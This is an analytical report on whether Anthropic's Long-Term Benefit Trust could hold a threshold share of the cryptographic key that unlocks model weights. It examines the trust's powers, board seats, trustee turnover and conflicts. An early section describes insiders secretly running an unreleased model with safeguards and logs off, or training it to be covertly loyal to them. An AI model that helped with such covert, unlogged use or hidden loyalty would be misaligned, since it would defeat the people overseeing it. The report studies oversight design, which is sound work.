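# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and other mission trusts as keyholders for AI model weights

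## What a mission trust is, and what holding a weight key would mean

A mission trust is a trust or foundation that holds control rights in a company to protect the company's stated mission. One example is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The LTBT's trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. A mission trust could in principle also hold a piece of the cryptographic key that unlocks a model, so that people inside the company could not run the model on their own authority. Holding a key is a separate job from electing directors, and a trust that elects directors well may be a poor choice of keyholder.

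### Model weights and the people who can reach them

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and for practical purposes they are the model. Anyone with a usable copy, suitable chips and some engineering skill can run or modify the model. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, but the finished weights can be copied by file transfer.

A developer normally keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers send requests to the model. It can then refuse a request, record it, close the customer's account or withdraw the model. None of these controls apply to a stolen copy of the weights. A thief can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

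An executive or engineer at the developer with enough access may be able to do much the same without stealing anything. They could run the model for private ends on the company's own machines, with the usual safeguards and logs switched off, or train it to be secretly loyal to them. Defences against theft may not detect either, because no file leaves the company.

Those defences can even make private use easier to hide. The usual way to protect weights is to limit who can access them, with fewer accounts, isolated machines and more secrecy about how the system works. This is sensible against a foreign intelligence service, but taken far enough, it leaves a handful of people with sole access and very few colleagues who could notice what they do with it.

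Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments includes a compliance framework that covers how it protects model weights. An Anthropic risk report has sections on weight security and on monitoring the use of its models inside the company. The company applies these controls to itself, and its leaders can presumably change them.

Inside access also becomes more valuable when a developer holds a model back. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause keeps a risky model away from the public, but it also means that only the company and those it admits can use any newer model it has. The same is true of any developer with a finished but unreleased model.

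### Splitting the key

A developer can encrypt its weights, which makes the stored files useless without a cryptographic key. If one person has the key, that person can unlock the model alone.

Cryptographers have known since the 1970s how to split a key into pieces so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it, while any smaller number reveals nothing about it. Each piece is called a key share, and the number needed to rebuild the key is the threshold. This is written k-of-n, so 3-of-5 means any three shares out of five. A keyholder is a person or body that holds a share and decides when to use it. A safe deposit box that opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's is a physical 2-of-2 arrangement. With 3-of-5, two keyholders can't rebuild the key by conspiring, and if two lose their shares, the other three can still rebuild it.

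A keyholder who hands over its share whenever the company asks is only storing it. To act as a check on the company, the keyholder has to know what the company means to do with the weights and be free to refuse.

A keyholder also could not approve every question a customer types. It might realistically decide on rarer events, such as loading a model onto new machines, starting a round of retraining, or copying the weights to another site. Once the weights are unlocked and running, withholding the key share does nothing unless the engineers have built the system to require it again.

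### How a company is governed

Stockholders own a corporation and elect its board of directors. The board appoints and supervises the chief executive, who runs the company. The company's basic rules are in its charter, a document it files with the state where it incorporates. Anthropic, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware.

When it introduced the LTBT, Anthropic pointed out that only stockholders have the right to elect directors, remove them or sue them. Companies also often pay directors partly in stock. All of this pushes a board towards the stockholders' financial interests.

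A company's charter can separate control from ownership by dividing stock into classes, each with its own votes and its own claim on the company's money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of them was for sale.

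| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other stockholders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The LTBT | Electing and removing the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board | None |
| F | The founders' company (the Founder LLC), as a single share | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the election of the other directors | None |
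| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The offering closed on November 20, 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that it comprised 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. The company had planned to issue the Class F share immediately before the offering's completion, so it presumably now exists.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of the people it affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The wording has changed at least once. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that the 2021 version aimed at humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", based on charter documents that the researcher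 Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware. Both versions are broad enough that directors could use either to defend very different decisions.

Anthropic thought the public benefit form was not enough. The form allows directors to weigh the public's interests against profit, but it gives the public no vote and no right to sue, so directors who neglect those interests still answer only to stockholders. Anthropic therefore created what it called a different kind of stockholder.

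### Purpose trusts and the LTBT

In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds property and manages it for somebody else. A parent might leave money with a trustee for a young child, who is the beneficiary. If the trustee wastes the money, someone acting for the child can go to court. A purpose trust has no such beneficiary, and its trustees manage the property to achieve a stated purpose.

A purpose cannot sue, so somebody else needs the right to enforce the trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped Anthropic design and draft the LTBT, describe who has that right in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Under Delaware's statute for purpose trusts, the LTBT's trust agreement (the document that sets the trust's internal rules) gives enforcement rights to the company and to any group of stockholders that has held a large enough stake for long enough. The lawyers name no enforcer who represents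 the public, which is a little awkward for a body whose purpose is the public's long-term benefit.

The LTBT took its present form in 2023. An earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, was already part of Anthropic's Series A investment documents in 2021, but it was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to rework the legal design and look for trustees. The LTBT is a Delaware purpose trust with five trustee seats, and its purpose mirrors the company's own. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, while the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies did not yet constrain AI companies. They also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led commercially, so they wanted a structure that could still make profits for investors. Anthropic argued that an ordinary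 board is less likely to serve the general public when a company's externalities are larger. Externalities are the costs and benefits that a deal imposes on people who never agreed to it, such as pollution, and Anthropic thought those of AI might be larger than any before. This account comes from the company and its own lawyers, who had every reason to present the design well, though Anthropic also called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to offer it as an example for others.

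### Electing directors and holding a key are different powers

When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined the trust in 2026, Anthropic described the LTBT as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The powers Anthropic has described are less direct than the power to approve deployments, which a reader could easily infer from that phrase.

Suppose the trustees learn that a small group inside the company plans to run an unreleased model for a purpose the trustees consider dangerous. They can ask for information and object. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that trustees advise Anthropic's leadership on major decisions, so the objection may well be influential. If it isn't, the trustees can remove Class T directors and elect others. The new directors have to meet, agree on a view and instruct the chief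 executive, who has to instruct the people with access to the weights. If the chief executive belongs to the group and doesn't pass on the instruction, the board has to find a new chief executive whom the staff will obey. The run might take only a weekend, so it could be over before these steps are complete.

Suppose the trust holds a key share and the group cannot reach the threshold without it. The group must then ask the trustees before it starts, and if they refuse, the model stays locked. The trustees do not have to persuade a board or depend on a leak to find out about the plan.

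For most other purposes, power over the board is much greater than the power that comes with holding a key. A keyholder can only approve or refuse the uses that need its share. It cannot replace a chief executive, pay for safety research or change a commercial strategy. It also has to answer promptly. Trustees can reasonably take a month to choose a director, but taking that long over a request for a key share may delay an urgent security repair.

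Anthropic designed the LTBT for the slower kind of work. In 2023 it wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions, and that it expected the board to make the important ones. It gave the example that the trust could ensure that the company's leaders have an incentive to give future models "nation-state level security". In that example the trustees make sure that others guard the weights well. If they held a key share, they would help guard the weights directly, which would be a new job for them.

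Accounts differ on how far the trust's existing powers go. In a Wall Street Journal report that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Theo Francis wrote that the trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. In 2023 Anthropic had described only a right to receive notice of certain major actions. Even a true veto over corporate decisions would differ from a key share. A veto is a legal prohibition, which someone with access to the weights can break and face the consequences afterwards, whereas a locked model cannot be run without the keyholders' cooperation.

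Formal authority also has a mixed record at AI companies. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but pressure from employees and investors brought him back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). A key share would not have settled that dispute, which was about who should lead the company, but a keyholder could face the same kind of pressure.

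On present evidence, the LTBT is only a candidate to hold a key share, since no public source identifies it as a keyholder. Anthropic's announcement of the trust and its lawyers' account both describe the trustees' powers at some length, and neither mentions a role in unlocking model weights. This does not quite rule out a private arrangement. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) noted that the trust agreement is not public and that the LTBT does not have to make public filings about it.

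### What an assessor has to find out

Anyone deciding whether to give a mission trust a key share, or judging an existing arrangement, needs answers to the questions below. Their order matters somewhat, because a bad enough answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. What can the trust already do, and does any of it reach the weights?
2. Who chooses the trustees, who pays them and who can replace them? Competence belongs here as well. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".
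3. Who can override the trust, meaning change, replace or dissolve it without the trustees' consent? Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the LTBT. If the people whom a key share should restrain can rewrite the trust, they may in effect control the share.
4. How have other mission-controlled companies behaved when investors, staff or governments pushed against the mission?
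5. Does the trust have the legal authority to hold a key, and to refuse to use it?
6. How many shares should there be, who should hold the others, and which uses of the weights should require them?
7. How could the arrangement fail? A trustee might lose a share or give in to a threat, and insiders might keep an unlocked copy that the key does not protect.
8. Given all of that, should the trust hold a share, or would some other body do the job better?

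## Establish what the Anthropic trust can already do

The LTBT's one strong power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees also have weaker powers to receive notice before certain transactions, see reports on new models and advise the company's leaders. None of the powers on public record gives them direct control over the weights. The closest is a right to advance notice when Anthropic plans to transfer a sufficiently capable model, so the terms of that right deserve more care than the rest.

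### Electing and removing directors

All of the trust's votes come from one share of Class T stock. It used to hold 1,000 shares, which Anthropic combined into one in September 2026, as loops noted. In the S-1, Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" can choose and dismiss the Class T directors, and that these directors make up a majority of the board's "authorized" members.

The word "authorized" refers to seats, not people, so an empty Class T seat still belongs to the trust even though nobody votes from it. "Generally" implies exceptions, and one of them could be in the Voting Agreement. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation (its charter) implies that the trust is a party to this agreement. In October, loops pointed out that the agreement was not public and might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways. Anthropic may have published it since then as part of the stock offering,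 so the exhibits to the S-1 are the first place to look.

In an emergency, the power to remove directors matters more than the power to elect them. By default, Delaware law lets stockholders remove a director without cause. If the board is staggered, meaning only some directors come up for election each year, stockholders can remove a director only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups with three-year terms once most of the co-founders have gone and their Class F stock no longer exists, Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). A keyholding arrangement meant to last that long needs a charter that still lets the trustees remove Class T directors without cause.

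The trustees cannot give a director orders. A Class T director has the same legal duties as any other director, and one who honestly finds the trustees' objection mistaken is entitled to vote against them. The trustees' formal recourse is to replace that director, but the replacement will also be free to disagree.

The trust also has no say in electing the other three directors, because Class T stock carries no general vote.

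### How the trust acquired its majority

The trust gained the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board in stages. Morley and colleagues described a five-member board on which the trust would elect one director, then two, then three. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) said these stages depended on time and fundraising, and that the trust would be able to elect a majority within four years.

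The exact trigger appears in an older version of the certificate, which a 2024 blog post, *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, quotes at length. The last stage would begin on the earlier of two dates:

- the close of business on May 24, 2027
- eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total.

The fundraising condition was met before the 2027 date. The trust became entitled to two of the five seats in July 2024 and to three in November 2024, about two and a half years before that date. The board must have made its $6 billion finding in about March 2024, eight months before November. Linking the date to fundraising was sensible because a company that raises money faster will probably build powerful models sooner.

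The trustees took much longer to use the right than to get it.

| Appointment | When the trustees could act | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | September 2023, as planned | Jay Kreps's election announced in May 2024 | About 8 months |
| Enough directors for a majority | November 2024 | Vas Narasimhan joined in April 2026 | About 17 months |
| Replacement for Kreps | May 2026 | Seat still vacant on October 7, 2026 | More than 4 months |

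When Narasimhan joined on April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. That majority ended when Kreps stepped down on May 22. By early October, nearly two years after the trust became entitled to a majority, its directors had held one for between five and six weeks in total.

This record is weaker evidence than it seems of how the trustees would act in an emergency. They can have good reasons to wait for a particular candidate, who may need to sell shares in a competitor or sit out a quiet period after leaving government. They can also keep a private list of people they could appoint the same day. Whether the LTBT has such a list isn't public. Anyone negotiating a key arrangement should ask to see one, or at least ask when the trustees last checked that the people on it were still willing.

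### The present board and its empty seat

The board now has seven seats, four of them Class T. The table follows the list loops compiled on October 7 and adds the roles Anthropic and KSL gave later that month.

| Director | Role | Who elected them |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President and chair of the board | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investors' director | Preferred stockholders |
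| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director | LTBT |
| Chris Liddell | Safety and risk committee | LTBT (by inference) |
| Vas Narasimhan | Safety and risk committee | LTBT |
| Vacant, formerly Jay Kreps | | LTBT |

Liddell's entry is an inference that loops made by elimination, because Anthropic did not say who appointed him. The right-hand column describes the company before its stock offering. The founders' company now dominates elections to the three seats that do not belong to the trust.

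Nobody appears to have announced a successor to Kreps. An October 27 Reuters report named the three sitting Class T directors and their roles but no fourth. The report came out more than three weeks before the offering closed, and the trustees could have filled the seat since. An assessor should treat the seat as vacant until Anthropic names someone.

The vacancy takes away the trust's majority on the seven-seat board. With all four Class T seats filled, the Class T directors win any vote on which they agree, by four to three. With one seat empty, the same disagreement produces a three-three tie. According to loops, the September 2026 certificate lets the chief executive break the tie if he is also a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei is a director, so in most disputes his side wins. To win a vote on a divided board, the trust needs all three of its directors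 and at least one of the other three.

The conflict-of-interest exception might help the trust in the vote that would matter most to it, whether to dismiss the chief executive, because he has an obvious personal stake. If the exception only takes away his tie-break, a three-three vote still fails, because a board motion needs a majority. If he also has to leave the vote, the trust's directors win three to two. Which applies depends on the wording of the certificate and the company's bylaws.

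Under Delaware's default rule, a board can act only if more than half of its total number of directors attend, which is four on a board of seven. If three of the seven were Class T directors, the other four could block a meeting by staying away, while four Class T directors could meet and decide without anyone else. A company can change this rule in its bylaws, within limits.

Electing a fourth director would give the trustees the majority and resolve all of these difficulties. They can do this without anyone's agreement unless the Voting Agreement says otherwise, so it is reasonable to ask them to fill the seat before giving the trust any new job.

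The trust looks strong on the safety and risk committee. If the inference about Liddell is right, the trust appointed both of its members, Narasimhan and Liddell. Weight security would fit into that committee's work. Because the trust controls most board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and is exempt from having an independent nominating and governance committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and governance committee.

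### Notice before a model is transferred

Anthropic has described "protective provisions" that require it to notify the trust before certain actions, and Morley and colleagues also mention this right to notice. According to loops, who read the September 2026 certificate, Anthropic has to notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. For key custody, this requirement matters far more than the others.

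This is the trust's only known power that concerns the models themselves. It suggests that whoever drafted the certificate thought handing over a powerful model, like selling the company, was serious enough that the trustees should hear about it first. A future key arrangement could build on this power, since the trust would already have a recognised interest in where the models go.

The summary by loops leaves the most important terms open, because it neither defines "sufficiently capable" nor gives a notice period for the model clause. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that the older certificate required Anthropic to give the trust five calendar days' notice before selling or transferring stock with half or more of the total votes. That clause covers shares, and nothing published shows that the same notice period applies to models.

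The certificate is a public document that anyone can order from the state of Delaware, so an assessor can settle these points by reading it. The version to read is the one now in force. loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before the stock offering closed, and the offering closed on November 20. Both the notice clause and the chief executive's tie-break may have changed. The reader should look for answers to these questions:

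- How does the clause measure capability, and who decides whether a model qualifies? If Anthropic decides, it can avoid giving notice by judging a model to be below the line.
- What counts as a transfer? A sale of the weights to another company surely does. Copying them to a cloud provider's machines, lending them to a government agency or moving them to a subsidiary may not.
- How long is the notice period, and does the clock start when the trustees receive the notice or when Anthropic sends it?
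- What happens if Anthropic gives no notice? A clause that makes the transfer void is much stronger than one that leaves the trustees to complain afterwards.

Even on a generous reading, the duty to give notice leaves large gaps. In the example from the previous section, a small group runs an unreleased model on the company's own machines. They would not have to give notice because they transfer nothing. The same is true of retraining a model in secret, and a thief would not give notice either. Where the duty does apply, it relies on the company to report its own plans, which is a weakness if the people making those plans are the ones the trustees should worry about. A key share has none of these gaps for any use that requires the share.

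### Notice or veto

The Wall Street Journal report in Bilanz described the trust as able to block important decisions. If those decisions included model transfers, the trust would already have, at least on paper, something fairly close to a keyholder's right of refusal.

Most of the evidence suggests that the trust has only a right to be notified. loops describes a duty to notify and presumes that the duty is meant to let the trust act through its directors if it dislikes the plan. The S-1's statement that Class T stock has no general voting rights fits this reading but doesn't prove it, because a company can give one stockholder a right of consent over particular actions without giving it a general vote.

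The trust has one real veto. According to loops, nobody can convert its Class T stock into ordinary stock without its consent. This veto protects the trust's own position but not the weights, and there may be other ways to change the trust.

The two accounts are consistent if the trust blocks decisions through its directors. A trust whose directors form a majority can block almost anything the board has to approve, so a journalist could fairly write that it can stop important decisions. That power would weaken whenever a seat is empty, and it would cover only decisions that reach the board. The trust agreement or another private document could instead contain a true veto, but this is less likely. Until someone produces the clause, an assessor should assume that the trust can receive notice of a model transfer but cannot forbid it.

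### Reports and advice

The trustees also get information and give advice. When Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment, it said the trustees advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions about AI's risks and its effects on society (Anthropic, 2026).

Under its procedures, Anthropic consults the trust before changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules under which more capable models require stronger safeguards, including stronger protection for their weights. The board then approves the change. As of 2025, the trustees also received two kinds of report before Anthropic released a model. A capability report covers what the model can do, particularly whether it could help someone cause serious harm, and a safeguards report covers the protections in place. The names and contents of these reports may have changed since.

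Such reports would be useful to a keyholder, who needs to know what a model can do before deciding whether to unlock it. Trustees who have read several of them will understand the company's risk decisions better than most outsiders. But trustees get the reports before a model's release, and its riskiest use may come even earlier, while it is still internal. Anthropic's staff also write the reports, so the trustees would need a way to check them, perhaps through someone with technical skill who works for the trust and whom Anthropic cannot dismiss.

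In its S-1, Anthropic explicitly denies the trust and its trustees any authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice, while executives and staff decide how to build, train and deploy Claude.

That denial matters for key custody because someone who approves or refuses requests to unlock a model is taking part in operations, perhaps every week. Anthropic could argue that a keyholder only applies a rule the board has already made, which might be right if the rule is narrow enough. But a trustee who refuses to unlock a model because the plan seems unwise is making a management decision by any ordinary standard. Anthropic would probably have to change its description of the trust, and perhaps the trust agreement,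 before the trustees could comfortably make such decisions.

### From an objection to a change in access

Suppose a trustee objects to how Anthropic is using a model and wants certain people to lose access to its weights. The fastest route is to persuade the chief executive, who could have the security team close the accounts the same afternoon. In a company on good terms with its trust, most disagreements would probably end this way. A key arrangement has to cover the cases where the chief executive disagrees.

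The formal route has six steps. The times below are rough estimates, and only the slow figure for the third step is based on the trust's own record. The first column of times assumes that everyone has prepared and wants to move fast.

| Step | Who acts | Prepared | Unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on an objection | Trustees | A few hours | 1–2 weeks |
| 2. Put it to the directors and executives | Trustees | A few hours | 1 week |
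| 3. Fill the vacant seat, or replace a director who disagrees | Trustees | 1 day | 4 months or more |
| 4. Call a board meeting and vote | Directors | 1–2 days | 1–2 weeks |
| 5. Pass the instruction on to staff | Chief executive | A few hours | Several weeks, if the board has to replace him first |
| 6. Close accounts and change credentials | Security staff | Up to 1 day | Several days |
| Total | | About 3–5 days | About 6 months |

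If four Class T directors were in place and agreed with the trustees, step 3 would be unnecessary. The prepared case would then take two to four days. The unprepared case would take about six weeks, provided the chief executive obeyed.

The third step can be short because the trust is the only holder of its class of stock and doesn't need to gather other stockholders for a meeting. Delaware law lets stockholders act by written consent unless the charter forbids it, so the trustees could in principle remove one director and elect another with a single document. The board, however, can act without a meeting only if every director consents, which won't happen in a dispute. Someone therefore has to call a meeting and give the notice the bylaws require, commonly a day or two.

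Three to five days would be very fast for a change of control over a large company, but too slow to stop a weekend's use of an unreleased model. If the clause on model transfers turns out to include a five-day notice period, the change would only just fit within it. The trustees would have to start on the day the notice arrived, and the five calendar days could include a weekend.

These totals also leave out the time before the trustees know something is wrong. The notice clause should deal with this delay for a model transfer. For private use inside the company, the trustees would depend on a report, a worried employee or a director who asks the right question, and they might never find out.

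A determined opponent could delay every step. Executives might dispute whether the trustees had validly removed a director, leaving two groups who each claimed to be the board. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles corporate disputes, has a fast procedure for deciding who the rightful directors are, but it still usually takes weeks. Meanwhile, the security staff would have to choose whose instructions to follow. Most would presumably keep obeying their current managers, who would still have access to the weights.

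The board could shorten much of this process without giving the trust a key share by adopting a standing instruction that the security team must suspend a named group's access to the weights until the board meets if a majority of trustees asks in writing. That would cut steps 2 to 5 and bring the prepared case down to about a day. It would also show whether the trustees can answer at night and agree quickly, which anyone offering them a key share would want to know. It would still depend on the security staff obeying and the trustees hearing about the problem in time.

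## Check how trustees are chosen, paid and replaced

The LTBT's sitting trustees elect new trustees for one-year terms, after consulting Anthropic. Trustees cannot own a stake in the company, but they can apparently go to work for it, as one did in August 2026. The trust has had at least one vacancy since December 2023 and no specialist in technical AI safety since April 2024. These weaknesses are tolerable in a body that elects directors a few times a year, but they would matter much more if the trustees held a key share.

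### How the trust chooses its members

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023, after what Anthropic described as a year-long search and interview process. The sitting trustees choose all later ones, which Morley and colleagues compare to how a nonprofit hospital fills its board. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Morley and colleagues mention no veto, so the trustees can presumably appoint someone over the objections of the directors and chief executive.

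In practice the company's leaders help with recruitment. When Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined the trust, he said in Anthropic's announcement that his talks with "Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" had convinced him that Anthropic took the risks seriously. Few candidates would join over the objections of Dario or Daniela Amodei. That could be a problem for a keyholder, which might have to refuse a request from them, though not for an ordinary board, whose members have to work with management.

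The lawyers explain the one-year term as a way to make trustees re-evaluate each other often. It also lets them drop a colleague within a year without giving a reason. Suppose a trustee whose term ends in June is asked in March to unlock a model for a training run. She knows that if she refuses, Anthropic can't dismiss her, but its executives can tell her colleagues that she is being unreasonable. Her colleagues would have to hear the executives out if the duty to consult covers re-election as well as first appointments.

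Neither Anthropic's announcements nor the lawyers' account gives the voting rule for these elections. If a simple majority of sitting trustees is enough, two people can choose the next trustee whenever the trust is down to three members, which has been the case for about 22 of the past 36 months.

### What to look for in the trust agreement

The trust agreement should settle most of the open questions. It became public on October 26, when Anthropic filed its S-1 with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts in the same filing, so it is worth checking that the trust agreement is complete.

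The announcements and the lawyers' account leave these points open:

- Who pays the trustees, how much, and can the company change or stop the payments?
- Can anyone remove a trustee before the term ends, and on what grounds?
- Does a trustee whose term has run out stay on until a successor arrives?
- Can trustees vote on their own re-election?
- Can a trustee discuss a job with Anthropic while serving, or take one straight afterwards?

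Even if the trust agreement doesn't cover early removal, a Delaware court can remove a trustee who breaches the trust or proves unfit. Only the company and its larger long-term stockholders are known to have the right to bring such a case. The public therefore cannot remove a trustee who approves everything, although the company can sue to remove one who approves nothing.

It would also help if Anthropic promised to publish any later changes to the agreement. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, already does this. In December 2023 the Oversight Board (2023) published an amendment to its trust agreement with the full amended text attached.

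### Pay and financial interests

In its S-1, Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested", as it did in 2023. Its clearest explanation of the phrase is that trustees have no financial stake in the company. That doesn't cover several other ways a trustee could gain from pleasing Anthropic.

| Financial tie | Position |
|---|---|
| Anthropic shares held by a trustee | Excluded |
| A fee for serving as a trustee | Not addressed in the announcements |
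| Donations to the organisation a trustee runs | Not addressed in the announcements |
| Anthropic shares inside a trustee's index funds | Not addressed in the announcements |
| A later job at Anthropic | Happened in August 2026 |

Now that Anthropic is listed, broad index funds will probably buy its shares, and any trustee with an ordinary pension may soon own a tiny part of the company. A sensible rule would ignore such small holdings.

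A trustee's fee would be dangerous if Anthropic could raise, cut or delay it. It would not be a serious problem if the amount were fixed in advance. All four current trustees have posts elsewhere, so none appears to depend on the trust for a living. But the trustees already depend on the company for support. Under an agreement that Morley and colleagues describe, they can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse a request, for instance to protect confidential customer information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

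Donations deserve more attention than they have had. Shortly before the offering, Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which Kahn reports will donate to philanthropic organisations. Lichtenberg puts the fund's stake at 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They own roughly 240 million shares each, so the pledges are worth about another $110 billion.

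The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Fontaine's think tank, the Center for a New American Security, is also a nonprofit. The leader of almost any nonprofit would want to stay on good terms with donors on this scale, even without owning shares. An assessor should ask whether either organisation has sought or received money from Anthropic, its fund or its founders, and whether a trustee in that position has to step aside from decisions.

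### Nine trustees in three years

Nine people have served on the trust since Anthropic named its first members in September 2023. Most dates below are from public announcements, so a trustee may have joined or left a little earlier.

| Trustee | Background at appointment | Joined | Left | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Sept 2023 | | |
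| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | Sept 2023 | Dec 2023 | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Sept 2023 | Apr 2024 | Government post in AI safety |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | Sept 2023 | Jan 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | Sept 2023 | Jan 2026 | End of term |
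| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment, former judge | Jan 2026 | Aug 2026 | Executive post at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Former Federal Reserve chair | July 2026 | | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Oct 2026 | | |

Lichtenberg reports that Bernanke joined in June, while Kahn reports July. July is the safer date because Anthropic announced the appointment on July 9, although the trustees could have elected him in June.

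The first two departures came quickly. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that Matheny left to pre-empt potential conflicts of interest and Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Both gave up their seats rather than hold two roles that might clash, which reflects well on them. The trustees were to elect replacements "in due course", and the first arrived 14 months after Christiano left.

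Anthropic does not number the trust's seats. The next table pairs each new trustee with the vacancy that had been open longest.

| Seat last held by | Vacant from | Filled by | Months empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | Dec 2023 | Fontaine | 18 |
| Christiano | Apr 2024 | Cuéllar | 21 |
| Bahl | Jan 2026 | Bernanke | 5½ |
| Robinson | Jan 2026 | Stubbs | 9 |
| Cuéllar | Aug 2026 | Nobody so far | 4 to date |

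On average, the trust's seats have been vacant for nearly a third of the time since December 2023. The trust had all five trustees only in its first few months, before it had elected any directors.

The trustees have become faster at filling vacancies, and filled the two from January 2026 in under half the time they took over the first two. Good trustees are hard to find because they need standing, spare time and freedom from conflicts with a company that deals with most of the technology industry and several governments. When Bernanke's arrival brought the trust to four members on July 9, Anthropic promised that one more trustee would follow, 杨 reported in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*. Within four weeks, the trust was back to three members.

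### The trustee who joined the company

That member, Cuéllar, left the trust for a job at Anthropic. He had joined the trust in January 2026, after a career that included the Supreme Court of California and three presidential administrations. According to Anthropic (2026), he planned at the time to leave the Carnegie Endowment in July and return to Stanford University to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme. Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer on August 4.

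Anthropic had an obvious reason to hire him. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, describes the appointment in the context of the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company and its disputes over export controls. A spokesperson said he could build consensus and had wide experience of government and expertise in AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic nombra director de asuntos globales para abordar política sobre IA* (2026). He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to *Anthropic任命前白宫官员应对特朗普AI监管挑战* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网. She chairs the board, so within weeks he went from helping to choose most of its directors to working for its chair.

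Anthropic's announcements about the trust mention no waiting period between serving as a trustee and working for the company. 杨's report listed Cuéllar among the trustees on July 9, 26 days before Anthropic announced his new job. If the trust agreement contains a waiting period, it must be very short, or somebody waived it.

The most useful missing fact is when he and the company first discussed the job. During his six and a half months on the trust, the trustees elected Vas Narasimhan to Anthropic's board and chose Bernanke as a fellow trustee. If the talks began in late July, he could have taken part in both decisions without a job in mind. If they began in the spring, he was considering a job at the company while helping to oversee it, and an assessor would want to know whether he told the other trustees and withdrew from any votes.

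Nothing public suggests he did anything improper, and he was clearly qualified for the post. He may bring a trustee's concerns into the company's leadership, which would be good for the mission. His is one of five departures, too few to establish a pattern.

The case still changes the incentives of the remaining trustees, who now know that Anthropic will hire from the trust, for a senior post and at short notice. Technology companies usually pay senior executives largely in stock, so a rule against trustees owning shares achieves little if a trustee can resign and receive shares the same month. A trustee who hopes for such a job may find the company's arguments a little more persuasive than she otherwise would, without noticing any change in her judgment. The effect is probably weakest on someone like Bernanke, whose career is already established, and strongest on younger people with technical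 skills.

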